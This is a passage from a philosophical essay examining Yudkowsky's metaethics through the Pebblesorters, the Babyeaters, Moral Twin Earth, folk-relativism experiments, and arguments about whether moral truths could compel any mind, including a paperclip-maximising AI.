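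But only some relativists accept that rule. An agent relativist judges people by the standard of their own community, and so thinks that the Babyeaters act rightly. An appraiser relativist judges everyone by the standard of whoever is judging. A human appraiser relativist condemns the Babyeaters, and also condemns baby-eating in an imagined world where humans love it. In the table, an agent relativist's answers change along each row, while an appraiser relativist's answers, like Yudkowsky's, change only between rows.

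Yudkowsky does differ from the appraiser relativist in how he interprets what Babyeaters say. An appraiser relativist thinks the single claim "eating babies is wrong" is true for humans and false for Babyeaters. Yudkowsky thinks the claim is simply true, and that a Babyeater who seems to deny it is talking about something else. He and the relativist would still condemn the same acts in every situation. The charge of relativism therefore has some force if it means appraiser relativism, but not if it means, as it often does in everyday talk, that whatever a society approves of is right for that society.

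### The nearest academic theories

Arbital lists several views in academic philosophy that closely resemble Yudkowsky's, including Frank Jackson's moral functionalism and the ideal-adviser theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton.

Jackson begins with common beliefs, such as that pain is bad, that we should normally keep promises, and that people tend to do what they think is right. Together, these beliefs connect moral words to one another and to ordinary facts, giving each word a role, much as the rules of chess give the bishop a role. On his view, rightness is whichever ordinary property best fits the role that "right" has once debate has improved these beliefs.

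Jackson's account is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a list together with the arguments that would change it. The main difference is that Jackson starts from shared beliefs, whereas the Arbital account fixes the meaning of "right" separately for each person at a single moment. On Yudkowsky's view, then, people mean the same thing by "right" only if their standards overlap enough, which he expects they do.

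Other philosophers define value by how we are disposed to respond. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) examines this approach. Smith opens with three claims that each seem plausible but are hard to combine: moral judgements express beliefs, anyone who makes a moral judgement must in some way be motivated to act on it, and motivation comes partly from desire. If beliefs and desires are separate, it is puzzling that a moral belief should motivate us. This is less puzzling if a moral belief is about what we would desire in better conditions. A woman who believes she would want to help her neighbour if she thought clearly, but has no wish to, is at odds with herself.

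David Lewis held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for him meant imagining it as fully as possible. To value something, in his sense, is to want to want it. An addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't doesn't value the drug.

Smith appeals to what we would want if we were fully rational, and Railton to what a fully informed version of a person would want for that person. This better-placed self is an adviser rather than a model to copy. A fully informed version of you wouldn't need to look up the train times, but would want you to.

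In their simplest form, dispositional theories get the pill case wrong. If right acts are those we would approve of under ideal conditions, then a pill that made us approve of murder even under those conditions would make murder right. A philosopher can prevent this by adding the word "actually", so that an act is right if we, as we actually are, would approve of it under ideal conditions. What is right then depends on our present dispositions, so the dispositions the pill would give us don't affect it.

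| Theory | What makes an act right | Would murder be right if everyone took the pill? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | We would value it under ideal conditions. | Yes, if the pill changed our ideal reactions. |
| Dispositional, with "actually" | We, as we actually are, would value it under ideal conditions. | No |
| Ideal adviser | Our informed or rational selves would want us to do it. | Yes, if the pill changed the advisers too. |
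| Moral functionalism | It has the property that best fits our improved moral beliefs. | No, if "our" beliefs are the ones we actually start from. |
| Yudkowsky's view | It does well by a fixed list of considerations. | No |

Smith has another answer to the pill example. He thinks fully rational people would converge on the same desires. If so, a pill could change what people want without changing what they would want if they were fully rational. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that convergence.

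### Does a fixed word make moral truth independent of us?

The pill test is easier to pass than it looks. Suppose a dealer invents the term "worth-today" for the price people actually pay for a thing today. If the diamond is worth $1,000, she can truthfully say that it would have been worth-today $1,000 even if everyone had been willing to pay $2,000. The price still depends on what people will pay, but her term refers to the actual price even when we imagine a different one. Adding "actually" to a dispositional theory does the same for approval. The pill no longer affects the verdict, but an act is still right because we would approve of it.

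Lewis saw this problem. He imagined that we had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. If the theory defines values as what we are "actually" disposed to value, we can't say that these things would then have been values. But we would have used the word "value" just as we do now, and we would have spoken truly in calling seasickness a value. Lewis thought that adding "actually" made the worry harder to state but didn't remove it.

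Yudkowsky has a better answer, because he leaves approval out of what makes an act right. On his account, killing is wrong because someone loses their life, and our disapproval is no part of the reason. English speakers gave "water" its meaning, but a sentence about water isn't about English speakers. If truths depended on us whenever we gave the words their meaning, the facts of chemistry would depend on us too. So on his account, the wrongness of killing is stance-independent.

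It is less clear that the whole standard qualifies. Yudkowsky includes the arguments that would sway us, and Arbital identifies what is right with the result of extrapolating a person's way of making decisions. This sounds like approval under ideal conditions again. Arbital defends the idea by comparing it to counting. Suppose a superintelligence told you how many grains of sand your brain would count on a beach if you knew everything it knew and could think very fast. You would learn how many grains there were, although your brain doesn't determine the number.

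The comparison works for sand because we can check a count against the grains. When we ask which moral arguments ought to persuade us, Yudkowsky gives us only the rest of our own standard to check against. He could reply that our rules for weighing arguments are as fixed as the list, but they would still be rules about what we find persuasive. So where an answer depends on those rules, his view is closer to Lewis's than it is in the simple case of killing.

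A realist like David Enoch would also question the comparison with the metre. It doesn't matter that people chose the metre, because feet describe the same mountain equally well. Moral standards compete in a way that units don't, since nobody can live by both ours and the Babyeaters'. Enoch wants one standard to have something in its favour that doesn't depend on anyone caring about it. What "water" refers to depends partly on the stuff in the lakes, which was there before anyone spoke, whereas on Chappell's reading our values alone determine what "right" refers to.

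Yudkowsky thinks Enoch is asking for something impossible. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he argues that we can't detach "should" from all particular standards and keep a pure "should" for comparing them. If he is right, no rival theory can supply what Enoch wants. But that doesn't show that Yudkowsky's own theory supplies it, and an error theorist could accept the whole argument.

Rigid designation alone doesn't secure stance-independence, because the dealer's invented term is just as rigid. Yudkowsky secures it for truths like the wrongness of killing with a separate claim, that the standard is about lives and happiness, not about approval. He can't offer independence in a stronger sense, because our attitudes still play a part in selecting the standard.

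## When humans and aliens clash, is there anything they disagree about?

The third realist claim on the list was that the same moral truths concern every agent. A clash between two species is a good test of it. If humans and aliens who want opposite things are answering the same question, at least one side is wrong. If they are answering different questions, both may be right, and learning more won't lead them to want the same things. Yudkowsky thinks they are answering different questions, and he invented two alien species to explain why.

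### The Pebblesorters

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. The Pebblesorters can't say what makes a heap correct, and they often argue about it. A leader named Biko once made a heap of 91 pebbles and declared it correct, and his followers copied him. Over the following centuries, educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was incorrect, and they scattered the heaps. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19.

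A heap is correct if its number is prime, although the Pebblesorters don't know this. Biko was wrong because 91 is 7 × 13, and the philosopher's two heaps were persuasive because 1,957 is 19 × 103. Some Pebblesorters, the Heap Relativists, conclude from the quarrelling that nothing makes a heap of 91 incorrect. They are mistaken, since 91 would have the same factors whatever anyone thought of it.

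Pebblesorters can therefore disagree with each other, make mistakes and learn from them. But they don't disagree with us. We agree that 91 isn't prime, but we would still leave a heap of 91 pebbles alone. If a human said nothing was wrong with the heap, a Pebblesorter who took this as a claim about its correctness would have misunderstood.

### The Babyeaters

This is easy to accept about the Pebblesorters because a passion for prime numbers looks so unlike morality. It is harder to accept about the Babyeaters, who first appear in *The Baby-Eating Aliens* (2009), the opening chapter of *Three Worlds Collide*. Yudkowsky wrote the novella partly to illustrate his views on metaethics.

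A Babyeater parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat nearly all of them. The children can talk, and they protest as they are being eaten. The custom began when the Babyeaters' ancestors could not grow enough food for all their young, and tribes punished any parent who hid a child. The Babyeaters now have the technology to limit births but refuse to use it because they regard the killing as a noble sacrifice. They love their children, value honour and friendship, and excuse reasonable mistakes. These feelings evolved from the emotions that enforced the killing, and the Babyeater word for "good" literally means "to eat children".

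A computer might well translate the Babyeaters' word for what they value as "good" or "moral". In *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Yudkowsky says this would be a mistake. With a better translation, he thinks, the Babyeaters would agree with us about what is moral, and we would agree with them about what is "babyeating". Both sides would also agree that they care about different things.

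A commenter in the thread applied the same idea to paperclip maximisers. Once the maximisers had scanned human brains to find out what "moral" means, they would agree that saving lives is moral. Humans would agree that turning the solar system into paperclips is "paperclipish", but the two sides would still fight over the solar system.

Another commenter compared the translation error to translating the Babyeaters' word for their own species as "human". The Babyeaters may use that word much as we use "human", but it refers to different creatures.

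Yet we translate some words by the part they play in people's lives. If islanders paid for fish with shells, we would translate their word for the shells as "money", although no shop at home would take them. The Babyeaters have a word that plays much the same part as our "good". They use it to praise each other, to bring up the children who survive, and to decide whom to punish. These uses are the reason to translate it as "good", which Yudkowsky argues against because of what the word applies to.

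Under his translation, the same moral truths concern every agent, but only in a weak sense. Rightness applies to everyone, so the Babyeaters act wrongly even though they don't care. But the babyeating standard also applies to everyone, and we fail it. Some of the Babyeaters' science fiction is about horrible monsters who don't eat their children. Realists who claim that the same moral truths concern every agent usually want more than a standard that can be used to judge everyone, since any standard can be used that way.

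### Spaniards, abolitionists and a treaty

A commenter objected that we could make Yudkowsky's argument about speakers of any two languages. An English speaker could say that morality is about protecting freedom, and that Spaniards, who supposedly care more about family duty, are talking about something else when they say *ética*. On this view, the two groups would agree about both morality and "familydutyhonoring". The commenter found this absurd because *ética* means "ethics", and thought the same reasoning applied to the Babyeaters.

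The argument also applies to people who speak the same language. The same commenter imagined a defender of slavery who says that morality is about the proper relationship between races, so abolitionists have changed the subject. This person would never have to answer the abolitionists' arguments.

Yudkowsky can reply that the Spaniards and the abolitionists, unlike the Babyeaters, share values with the people they disagree with. English and Spanish speakers both care about freedom and family, even if they weigh them differently, so each can give reasons that the other already takes seriously. Many people who accepted slavery also cared about suffering, and abolitionists could appeal to that. The Babyeaters already know that their children suffer, and it doesn't change their minds. This is a good reply if human standards overlap enough, but Yudkowsky needs evidence about people to show that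 they do.

Another commenter asked what it would mean to tell a Babyeater, "We should sign a treaty banning the development and use of antimatter weapons." If "should" refers to the human standard, the Babyeater has no reason to be interested. Yet the sentence seems to be a single proposal that both sides could accept for their own reasons.

A defender of Yudkowsky suggested that a good treaty would be right, given that the Babyeaters exist, and would also be the babyeating thing to do, given that humans exist. Each side would sign it for its own reasons, and a human could propose it by saying "Let us sign this treaty." The objector agreed that the two sides would have different reasons, but thought "We should sign this treaty" was the natural way to propose it and saw no point in defining "should" in a way that ruled this out.

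A third commenter suggested that "should" also has a sense to do with rationality, in which both sides should sign the treaty if it serves their aims. English already seems to use the word this way. If one murderer tells another, "We should dump the body in the river," he is giving practical advice, not claiming that it would be morally right. So the treaty case shows that humans and Babyeaters can share this sense of "should", but not that they share a moral one.

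### Do humans share a subject?

Richard Chappell had already raised the problem in 2008 for disputes between humans. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob's claim is about Bob's standard and Sally's is about hers, it is hard to see how they disagree.

Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that a disagreement requires a shared subject and the possibility of error. Bob can be wrong about what his own standard implies. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can perceive, or be confused about consciousness and so about what makes something a person. He may also have rejected his religious upbringing without noticing that it still affects his judgement.

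Whether Bob and Sally are talking about the same thing depends on how similar their standards are. Each thinks that most people would agree with them if they knew the facts and heard the arguments. If their standards are similar enough to give the same answer about abortion, at least one of them is wrong about abortion. Otherwise, they are talking about different things and are mistaken in thinking that they disagree.

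Chappell liked this as an account of everyday disputes, but he thought Bob and Sally would disagree even if Bob's standard really forbade abortion and Sally's really allowed it. He called denying this "a hefty bullet to bite", because he thinks people's moral judgements aim at a standard that all fully reasonable agents share. He also asked about a case where Bob is too irrational for any argument to persuade him. If Bob's standard depends on what would persuade him, Yudkowsky may be unable to call him mistaken. Yudkowsky could answer that Bob's standard also determines which influences on his thinking are legitimate, and that it need not count stubbornness as one of them.

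Yudkowsky expects cases like the one Chappell described to be very rare among humans. He thinks even a psychopath is talking about the same thing as the rest of us if, when fully informed, they would take a pill that made them care about other people. But some commenters thought plenty of ordinary people would take a pill that made them psychopaths, at least if it had few social consequences.

The comments also contain a real disagreement. One commenter didn't eat steak, partly because cows may feel pain and fear death, and asked whether any discovery about cattle brains would make the two sides agree. Another answered that they already accepted those facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. Some argument might change one of their minds, but neither had found it.

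In the 2010 thread, Yudkowsky accepted that humans may sometimes be talking about different subjects when they seem to disagree. He called this a "rather drastic assumption" because it would end the discussion. He thinks we owe each other the courtesy of listening to the arguments and presuming that we really do disagree. This is good advice, because otherwise a slaveholder could dismiss abolitionists' arguments by saying they had changed the subject. But courtesy only gives us a reason to treat the subject as shared, not evidence that it is. Yudkowsky's evidence is that human brains are very similar. One critic wanted him to talk about "morality-Joe" and "morality-Jane" until he had shown that they were the same.

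Standards can also overlap in part. Another commenter invented the Zaee, winged aliens who are much like us except that they think it wrong for a mother to keep raising her son once he is ready to fly. The commenter asked whether the Zaee are interested in morality or in something that only resembles it. Bob and Sally's case suggests that the answer could depend on the question. If the two standards agree about theft, a human and a Zaee can really disagree about whether a particular act was theft. But they may not be asking the same question when they ask whether the mother should give up her son, even if both use the word "should".

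### The missionary and Moral Twin Earth

The British philosopher R. M. Hare used a similar story in 1952 to argue for the opposite conclusion. A missionary arrives on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that translates one of their words as "good". The missionary applies the word to meek and gentle people, while the cannibals apply it to bold people who collect a lot of scalps. Hare thinks the translation is correct because both sides use the word to commend people. They therefore disagree about whom to commend.

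Hare would presumably have said the same about the Babyeaters, but this would not help a realist much. He thought that people use "good" mainly to commend, not to describe, so the missionary and the cannibals share a practice of commending. Sharing that practice doesn't imply that there is a fact about goodness that one of them has got wrong.

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used the same kind of case against naturalist realists, who think moral words refer to natural properties. They started from Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where people use the word "water" for a different liquid that fills their lakes. If someone from Twin Earth told us that water isn't H2O, we wouldn't think they were contradicting us, because their word refers to something else.

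Horgan and Timmons then described Moral Twin Earth. Its people use "right" and "wrong" to guide their lives, as we do. But suppose they feel guilt more easily than we do and sympathy less easily, so their moral words track certain duties while ours track the consequences of actions. An Earthling might say it was right to kill one person to save five, and a Twin Earthling might say it was wrong. The argument against the naturalist has four premises.

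1. If the naturalist is correct about how moral words get their meaning, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets.
2. In that case, the Earthling and the Twin can both be speaking truly.
3. If both can be speaking truly, they don't disagree.
4. But they do disagree.

If all four are true, the naturalist is wrong about how moral words get their meaning. Horgan and Timmons's main target was the theory that "right" refers to whatever property causes us to use the word as we do. Yudkowsky doesn't hold that theory, but he faces a similar problem if our values determine what "right" refers to.

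The first premise is questionable in his case because the Twins are much more like us than the Babyeaters are. If both sides would reach the same view of killing one to save five after hearing the best arguments, Yudkowsky could say that they are already talking about the same thing. Some realists instead reject the premise because of reference magnetism, the idea that some properties are so fundamental that words tend to refer to them even when speakers use the words differently.

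If the two standards would remain different, Yudkowsky has to deny that the Earthling and the Twin disagree. Most philosophers who discuss the case find this hard to accept. However, the philosopher Janice Dowell argued in 2016 that their intuitions about the case are poor evidence. English speakers know a good deal about what English words mean, but the Twins speak a different language that only sounds like English, so knowing how to use our word "right" doesn't show us whether theirs means the same thing.

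Dowell's point weakens the argument against Yudkowsky, but it also gives him less reason to be confident about the Babyeaters. If we can't tell by intuition whether an imaginary alien's word means "right", both sides need a theory of how such words get their meaning.

Naturalists have other replies. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) argue that moral disagreements between communities create no special problem for analytic naturalism, despite the common charge that naturalists can't make sense of them. Analytic naturalism is the family of views that includes Jackson's theory, which is close to Yudkowsky's.

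### Disagreement in attitude and plan

The third premise, that two people don't disagree if they can both be speaking truly, may also be false. In 1937, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the example of two friends planning an evening out. One wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert. Neither needs to have a false belief, but they can't both get their way if they spend the evening together. Stevenson later called this a disagreement in attitude, and thought moral disputes normally involve one.

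Allan Gibbard developed a similar idea in 2003. He thinks that judging an act to be the thing to do is a kind of planning, and that we can plan for situations we will never face. A human may plan to spare the children if she were in a Babyeater's place, while the Babyeater plans to eat them. On Gibbard's view, the two disagree in plan about the same situation.

Ordinary speakers seem to use "disagree" for conflicts of intention, even when no beliefs conflict. *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree* (2023) reports two studies of such a case, which English speakers tended to describe as a disagreement.

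Yudkowsky could accept most of this. He wrote in 2008 that a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser don't disagree, unless "disagreement" covers agents who have nothing to say to each other. But as the treaty case shows, two such agents could have something to say, because they could negotiate over how to divide the available metal, even if neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

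So humans and Babyeaters can disagree in attitude and in plan while accepting all the same facts. This explains why their conflict feels like more than a mistranslation. But it doesn't give a realist a shared moral truth, because neither side has to be mistaken about anything. Some philosophers suggest that people in such conflicts may also be arguing about how to use a moral word, which they call metalinguistic negotiation.

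### What ordinary people say

Philosophers have often assumed that most people think at least one side must be wrong in a moral dispute. Early experiments supported this assumption. In one, about 78% of participants took a side when one man said it was fine to hit people just because you feel like it and another said it wasn't. The rest said there was no fact of the matter. However, the people disagreeing in these experiments usually seemed to come from the same culture.

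In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011) tried more distant cases. They asked 223 students in New York about a man who kills his child for being unattractive, and about another who tests a new knife by stabbing a stranger. In each case, a classmate thought the act was wrong and someone else thought it was permissible. Depending on the participant, that other person was an ordinary American student, a member of an invented Amazonian warrior tribe called the Mamilons, or a Pentar, an alien with no interest in love or friendship whose main goal is to make more equilateral pentagons.

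On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), participants rated the claim that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for the American student, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. In a later study, 61 students considered all three cases, and the averages still fell, from 5.2 to 4.3 to 3.7. A study of 151 students in Singapore found the same pattern.

Another study varied whether the person who committed the crime was American or Algerian. This made little difference overall, but the identity of the person judging him still mattered a great deal. The answers therefore seem to fit appraiser relativism, which uses the judge's standard, better than agent relativism. People were also less relativist about ordinary facts. The average was 5.5 when a classmate and a Mamilon disagreed about whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter, or about where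 pasta comes from, and 3.3 when they disagreed about robbing a charity or breaking a promise to a sick child's mother.

These results suggest that many people don't think a pentagon-making alien has to be mistaken about morality. They may still think the alien disagrees with us. Khoo and Knobe (2018) tested this with the stabbing case in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*. In their largest experiment, they asked some of the 521 participants whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect, and the others whether the two speakers disagreed. The table shows the average ratings on the same scale.

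| Who thinks the stabbing was not wrong | At least one judgement must be incorrect | The two speakers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| An American student | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| A member of an Amazonian tribe | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| A Pentar | 4.2 | 5.8 |

People were almost as sure that the human and the Pentar disagreed as they were that the two Americans did, but they were much less sure that either of them had to be wrong. Each participant answered only one of the questions, so the experiment didn't show directly that the same person would give both answers. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many would. In another experiment, no significant gap appeared when a human and a Pentar argued about whether Napoleon went into battle by helicopter.

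On Khoo and Knobe's account, people disagree when they make conflicting proposals about what everyone in a conversation should accept, even if their claims can all be true. So if ordinary usage is a guide, the third premise of the Moral Twin Earth argument is false. Yudkowsky's claim that we don't disagree with the Babyeaters also sounds odd in ordinary English, although many people seem willing to accept that the aliens needn't be saying anything false.

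The basic finding has been replicated, but researchers dispute what it means. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists a successful replication by Cova and colleagues in 2018. Sousa, Allard and colleagues repeated the design with 615 adults in *Folk Moral Objectivism* (2021) and got averages of 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3 for the American, the Mamilon and the Pentar. They then asked participants what they had assumed about each judge, and many doubted that the Pentar understood that the victim didn't want to be stabbed. Those participants may have thought that the human and the Pentar were judging different acts.

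This can't be the whole explanation. The Pentar still got lower ratings after Sousa and colleagues allowed for two of these assumptions in their analysis. Their second study made clear that the victim was innocent and had not consented. Most participants now said that only the American was correct when the other judge was a Mamilon, but only about half said so when it was a Pentar. In a third study, which varied how well the alien could understand the harm, a high proportion of participants said that only the human was correct.

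People may also have misread the questions. Bush and Moss (2020) argue in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* that most participants in this kind of research don't take the questions to be about metaethics, or at least not in the way the researchers intend. Someone who says two people could both be correct might only mean that each has a point.

None of these experiments directly tested whether the Babyeaters' word means "good". The researchers told participants that the alien thought the stabbing was "morally permissible" or not "morally wrong", so they had already translated the alien's words. A better test would describe how the aliens use their word and what they apply it to, and then ask people how to translate it.

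## Must a moral truth be able to move every mind?

The Babyeaters know that their children suffer, and they eat them anyway. If killing children is wrong whatever anyone thinks, it may seem that the Babyeaters should be able to discover this, and that the discovery should make a difference to them. Two of the six realist claims are similar. One is that sufficiently informed minds would converge on the moral truths. The other is that those truths have authority, meaning that they give even an agent who doesn't care about them a reason to comply.

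### Strong moral realism

Roko, a LessWrong contributor, wanted a version of realism that would make a practical difference. In *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, he defined strong moral realism as the claim that, given enough computing power and an accurate scientific picture of the world, all or almost all beings, whether human, alien or AI, would agree on what physical state the universe ought to be in and help bring it about. A strong moral realist therefore expects a paperclip maximiser to give up paperclips and pursue what is right once it learns enough science.

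Roko had once given this view some credence. He thought that most academic realists believe something much weaker, which makes the same predictions as anti-realism. He supposed that "good" stands for Yudkowsky's long list and that it is a fact whether something fits the list. We would still have no reason to expect aliens to have discovered the same list, and they wouldn't change theirs to match if we told them how we came to have ours. An anti-realist who thinks only that humans care about the things on the list would expect the same. Roko concluded that some people call their moral views "facts" to make them seem authoritative.

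He had made a similar point in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* by comparing moral facts with physical ones. Nothing travels faster than light, so an alien in the Andromeda galaxy would need at least 2.5 million years to get here, whether or not it cared about that limit. But a paperclip maximiser could agree that it is a moral fact that everyone ought to respect human rights, and still go on making paperclips.

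Some facts don't constrain us the way the speed of light does. The evidence strongly supports the view that the Earth is billions of years old, but a creationist can still refuse to believe it. Many realists think moral facts are like facts about what the evidence supports, in that people can ignore them but are wrong to. Roko could answer that ignoring evidence makes it harder to get what you want. A creationist who drills for oil using a 6,000-year history of the Earth will probably find less of it. The paperclip maximiser, however, may ignore morality and still get all the paperclips it wants, unless other agents punish it.

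### Can aliens settle a question in philosophy?

Toby Ord replied that strong moral realism is an empirical claim, not a philosophical one, and belongs to something like exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth. Clever beings might refuse to believe any philosophical or mathematical truth, so a moral claim could be true even if some of them rejected it. Ord thought strong moral realism was false, but he wouldn't have been surprised if very different beings agreed considerably about how to transform the world.

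Agreement wouldn't prove realism either. One commenter imagined surveying 1,000 advanced civilisations that had developed independently, and thought that broad agreement on some moral claim would be evidence that morality is part of the natural world. It would be some evidence, but how strong would depend on the claim. Any species that builds a civilisation probably needs a rule against killing neighbours, so evolution could explain why they all had one. It would be stronger evidence if they all thought it wrong to hurt animals that could never help them or fight back, because that belief does much less for a species' survival.

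Roko answered that a philosophical claim isn't worth much if intelligent agents across the universe wouldn't largely agree on it. He also said that AI designers need to know whether strong moral realism is true, since it affects what a powerful AI would do, but can ignore the difference between weak realism and anti-realism. This is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it gives no reason to think that weak realism is false. Roko's further claim that the dispute over weak realism is empty needs a separate argument.

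Another commenter thought Roko was half right. Realism makes no predictions on its own, but it does when combined with a method for finding moral truths. A realist who thinks that careful reflection usually leads people toward moral truth should expect careful thinkers to agree more as they reflect. If they don't, she has to give up either her realism or her confidence in reflection, and Ord argues that she can keep her realism.

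### Arguments that would convince any mind

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that for any argument, however convincing we find it, at least one possible mind would reject it. He considers all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are up to about 2 to the power of a trillion of them, so a claim about every one of them has that many chances to be false.

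The number of possible minds doesn't by itself show that no argument could convince them all, since some claims are true of every member of an infinite set. For example, no even number above 2 is prime. Yudkowsky's other argument is stronger. Suppose a mind agrees with an argument when one of its transistors puts out +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with an extra part that sets the output to −3 volts at that moment. Yudkowsky pictures this part as a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor. An argument that convinced every possible mind would have to stop this part from working, which no argument can do. Whether an argument compels agreement therefore depends on the mind that hears it.

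The same is true of evidence, since minds with different priors can all follow the laws of probability and still draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In Yudkowsky's view, we can't settle the matter by appealing to a judge with no prior beliefs, because removing every assumption from a mind would leave a rock.

Yudkowsky was writing against people who thought any sufficiently advanced AI would have to discover the true morality, so nobody needed to program it in. Some of them hoped an AI free of human control would become virtuous on its own. He lists his 1996 self among them.

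Some readers took his argument to refute moral realism. A LessWrong post from 2013, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, points out that the argument applies equally to other subjects. Some possible minds reject the rule that if A is true, and A implies B, then B is true. Others expect the future to be unlike the past, and they take the past failures of this expectation as evidence that it will succeed next time. The existence of such minds doesn't show that there is no truth about the age of the Earth, so it doesn't show that there is none about morality.

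A commenter replied that people hope to persuade every mind that is sane and intelligent enough, not rocks or minds that can't reason. Such minds would all eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics, or whatever theory turns out to be better, but a sane and intelligent paperclip maximiser might never come to value life or justice.

Others wondered whether "sane" just meant "convinced by the arguments that convince us". One answer was that a mind is sane if it tends to draw true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. Someone then asked why the paperclip maximiser passes this test, since it doesn't seem to draw true conclusions about morality. The reply was that it knows what is moral but doesn't care.

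If that is right, the maximiser differs from the creationist because it has no false beliefs that more evidence could correct. It has no wish to act on its true beliefs.

### Persuasion, motivation and reasons

"There are no universally compelling arguments" could therefore mean three different things, depending on what a compelling argument is supposed to do.

| What a universally compelling moral argument would do | Apparent counterexample | Must a robust realist believe in such arguments? |
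|---|---|---|
| Persuade every mind that hears it | The mind with the little grey man | No |
| Motivate every mind that hears it | A paperclip maximiser that knows murder is wrong and doesn't care | No |
| Identify a reason that every mind has | An agent with no reason to do what is right | Yes |

A man whose house is filling with gas has a reason to leave, even if he can't smell the gas and doesn't believe his neighbour's warning. So people can have reasons they don't recognise, as well as reasons that don't motivate them, like the depressed woman's reason to help her friend. A robust realist thinks the paperclip maximiser has a reason of this kind not to kill people. She can accept everything Yudkowsky says about the little grey man, because she never claimed that moral truths could control a mind.

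Realists who think that a moral judgement must bring some motivation can also accept that the maximiser is unmoved. They would say that it knows which acts humans call wrong but hasn't itself judged murder to be wrong, just as an atheist can list the acts that a church considers sinful without believing in sin.

An engineer can build a mind that a moral truth doesn't persuade, or one that it doesn't motivate, but building such a mind doesn't settle whether it has a reason to act on that truth. Immanuel Kant, for example, thought that the basic moral law binds every rational agent, including those who reject it. The grey man doesn't refute this, since Kant could say that the law still binds a mind controlled by the grey man, and that the mind is failing to respond to it.

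But a realist still has to explain what it is to have such a reason. The man in the house presumably wants to live, and this wish might be what gives him a reason to leave. The paperclip maximiser has no wish that morality could serve, so it is much less obvious that it has any reason to be moral. The realist can't answer that the maximiser would change its mind if it thought for longer, because it might not.

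### Realism as a prediction about AI

Some recent writing on AI uses moral realism to predict how machines will behave. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares moral truths to mathematical ones. Humans, aliens and AIs can all check the same proof, so if moral truths are real in the same sense, she thinks there is a "decent chance" that humans and AIs will agree on values. She says that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, since a free agent can choose to do wrong. Yet she concludes that if realism is true, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values, whether or not its designers want it to.

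Besides realism, this conclusion requires that the AI can discover the moral truths, which is a form of convergence, and that it wants to act on them. Sekatskaya seems to build this motivation into the phrase "genuine moral agent". If the phrase means an agent that pursues what is good, her conclusion follows, but realism gives us no reason to expect that an AI will be one. If it means an agent that can understand moral rules and choose whether to obey them, the AI might choose not to.

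Lu (2026, *Meta-ethics and AI*) would say that an AI has an ethics of its own only if it can work out moral principles for itself, intends to act on them, and can revise them after reflection. Lu treats these as separate conditions, so a machine could be excellent at working out the principles without intending to follow them.

Someone can also be hopeful about AI without accepting moral realism. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal, because the thesis assumes an unrealistic separation between intelligence and values. If this is correct, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser may be very unlikely. But that would be a fact about how minds develop, and it could be true even if there were no moral truths. A realist can also accept the thesis, since a machine could know the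 moral truth and ignore it.

### The chauvinism charge

Robust realism requires that morality give everyone reasons, so it matters whether Yudkowsky's view can support that claim. The commenter komponisto thought the view was open to a charge of chauvinism. If we prefer one thing and the Babyeaters another, why should we do what we prefer rather than what they prefer? komponisto thought the correct answer was "because that's what we prefer". People might dislike this answer because it seems to allow human cultures to trample on each other whenever they think their values differ.

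Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks the word "should" already refers to our moral standard, so asking "Why should we follow our standard?" amounts to asking whether it is right to do what is right. He answers yes, because children should live and be happy, which is the same reason he gave when he denied being a relativist. In the 2010 thread, he added that he didn't see why he ought to care about a standard that had nothing to do with morality.

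Another commenter in the thread wasn't satisfied and asked why they should feel obliged to act morally rather than "paperclippishly". A defender of Yudkowsky asked what "should" could mean here if it wasn't a moral "should". The commenter wanted a reason that would motivate a rational person, and complained that the argument was circular and could only satisfy people who already accepted it. The defender replied that "What is 2 + 3?" has a true answer even if some other creature would prefer to know what 6 × 7 is.

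Yudkowsky's reply works when someone objects that it is unfair to impose our values on others. Fairness is one of our values, so we can judge the objection by our own standard, and sometimes we should accept it. Most people's standards include respect for other people's freedom and some caution about their own judgement. So Yudkowsky's view doesn't imply that one human culture may trample on another.

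Like Yudkowsky's answer to the charge of circularity, this answer works less well against someone who asks what makes our standard better than its rivals. One reader of his 2008 posts worried that a Pebblesorter could make the same argument just as well using Pebblesorter words. Yudkowsky agrees. He writes "p-better" for what the Pebblesorters mean by "better", and accepts that they are p-better than us, but he thinks we have no reason to care about being p-better.

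That is a good reason for us to keep saving children. But by the same reasoning, a Pebblesorter has no reason to care about being better. Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise, so his view doesn't give morality the authority that robust realists claim for it. As one commenter noted, his view implies that an act can be morally required without being rationally required.

### Rules for people who don't care

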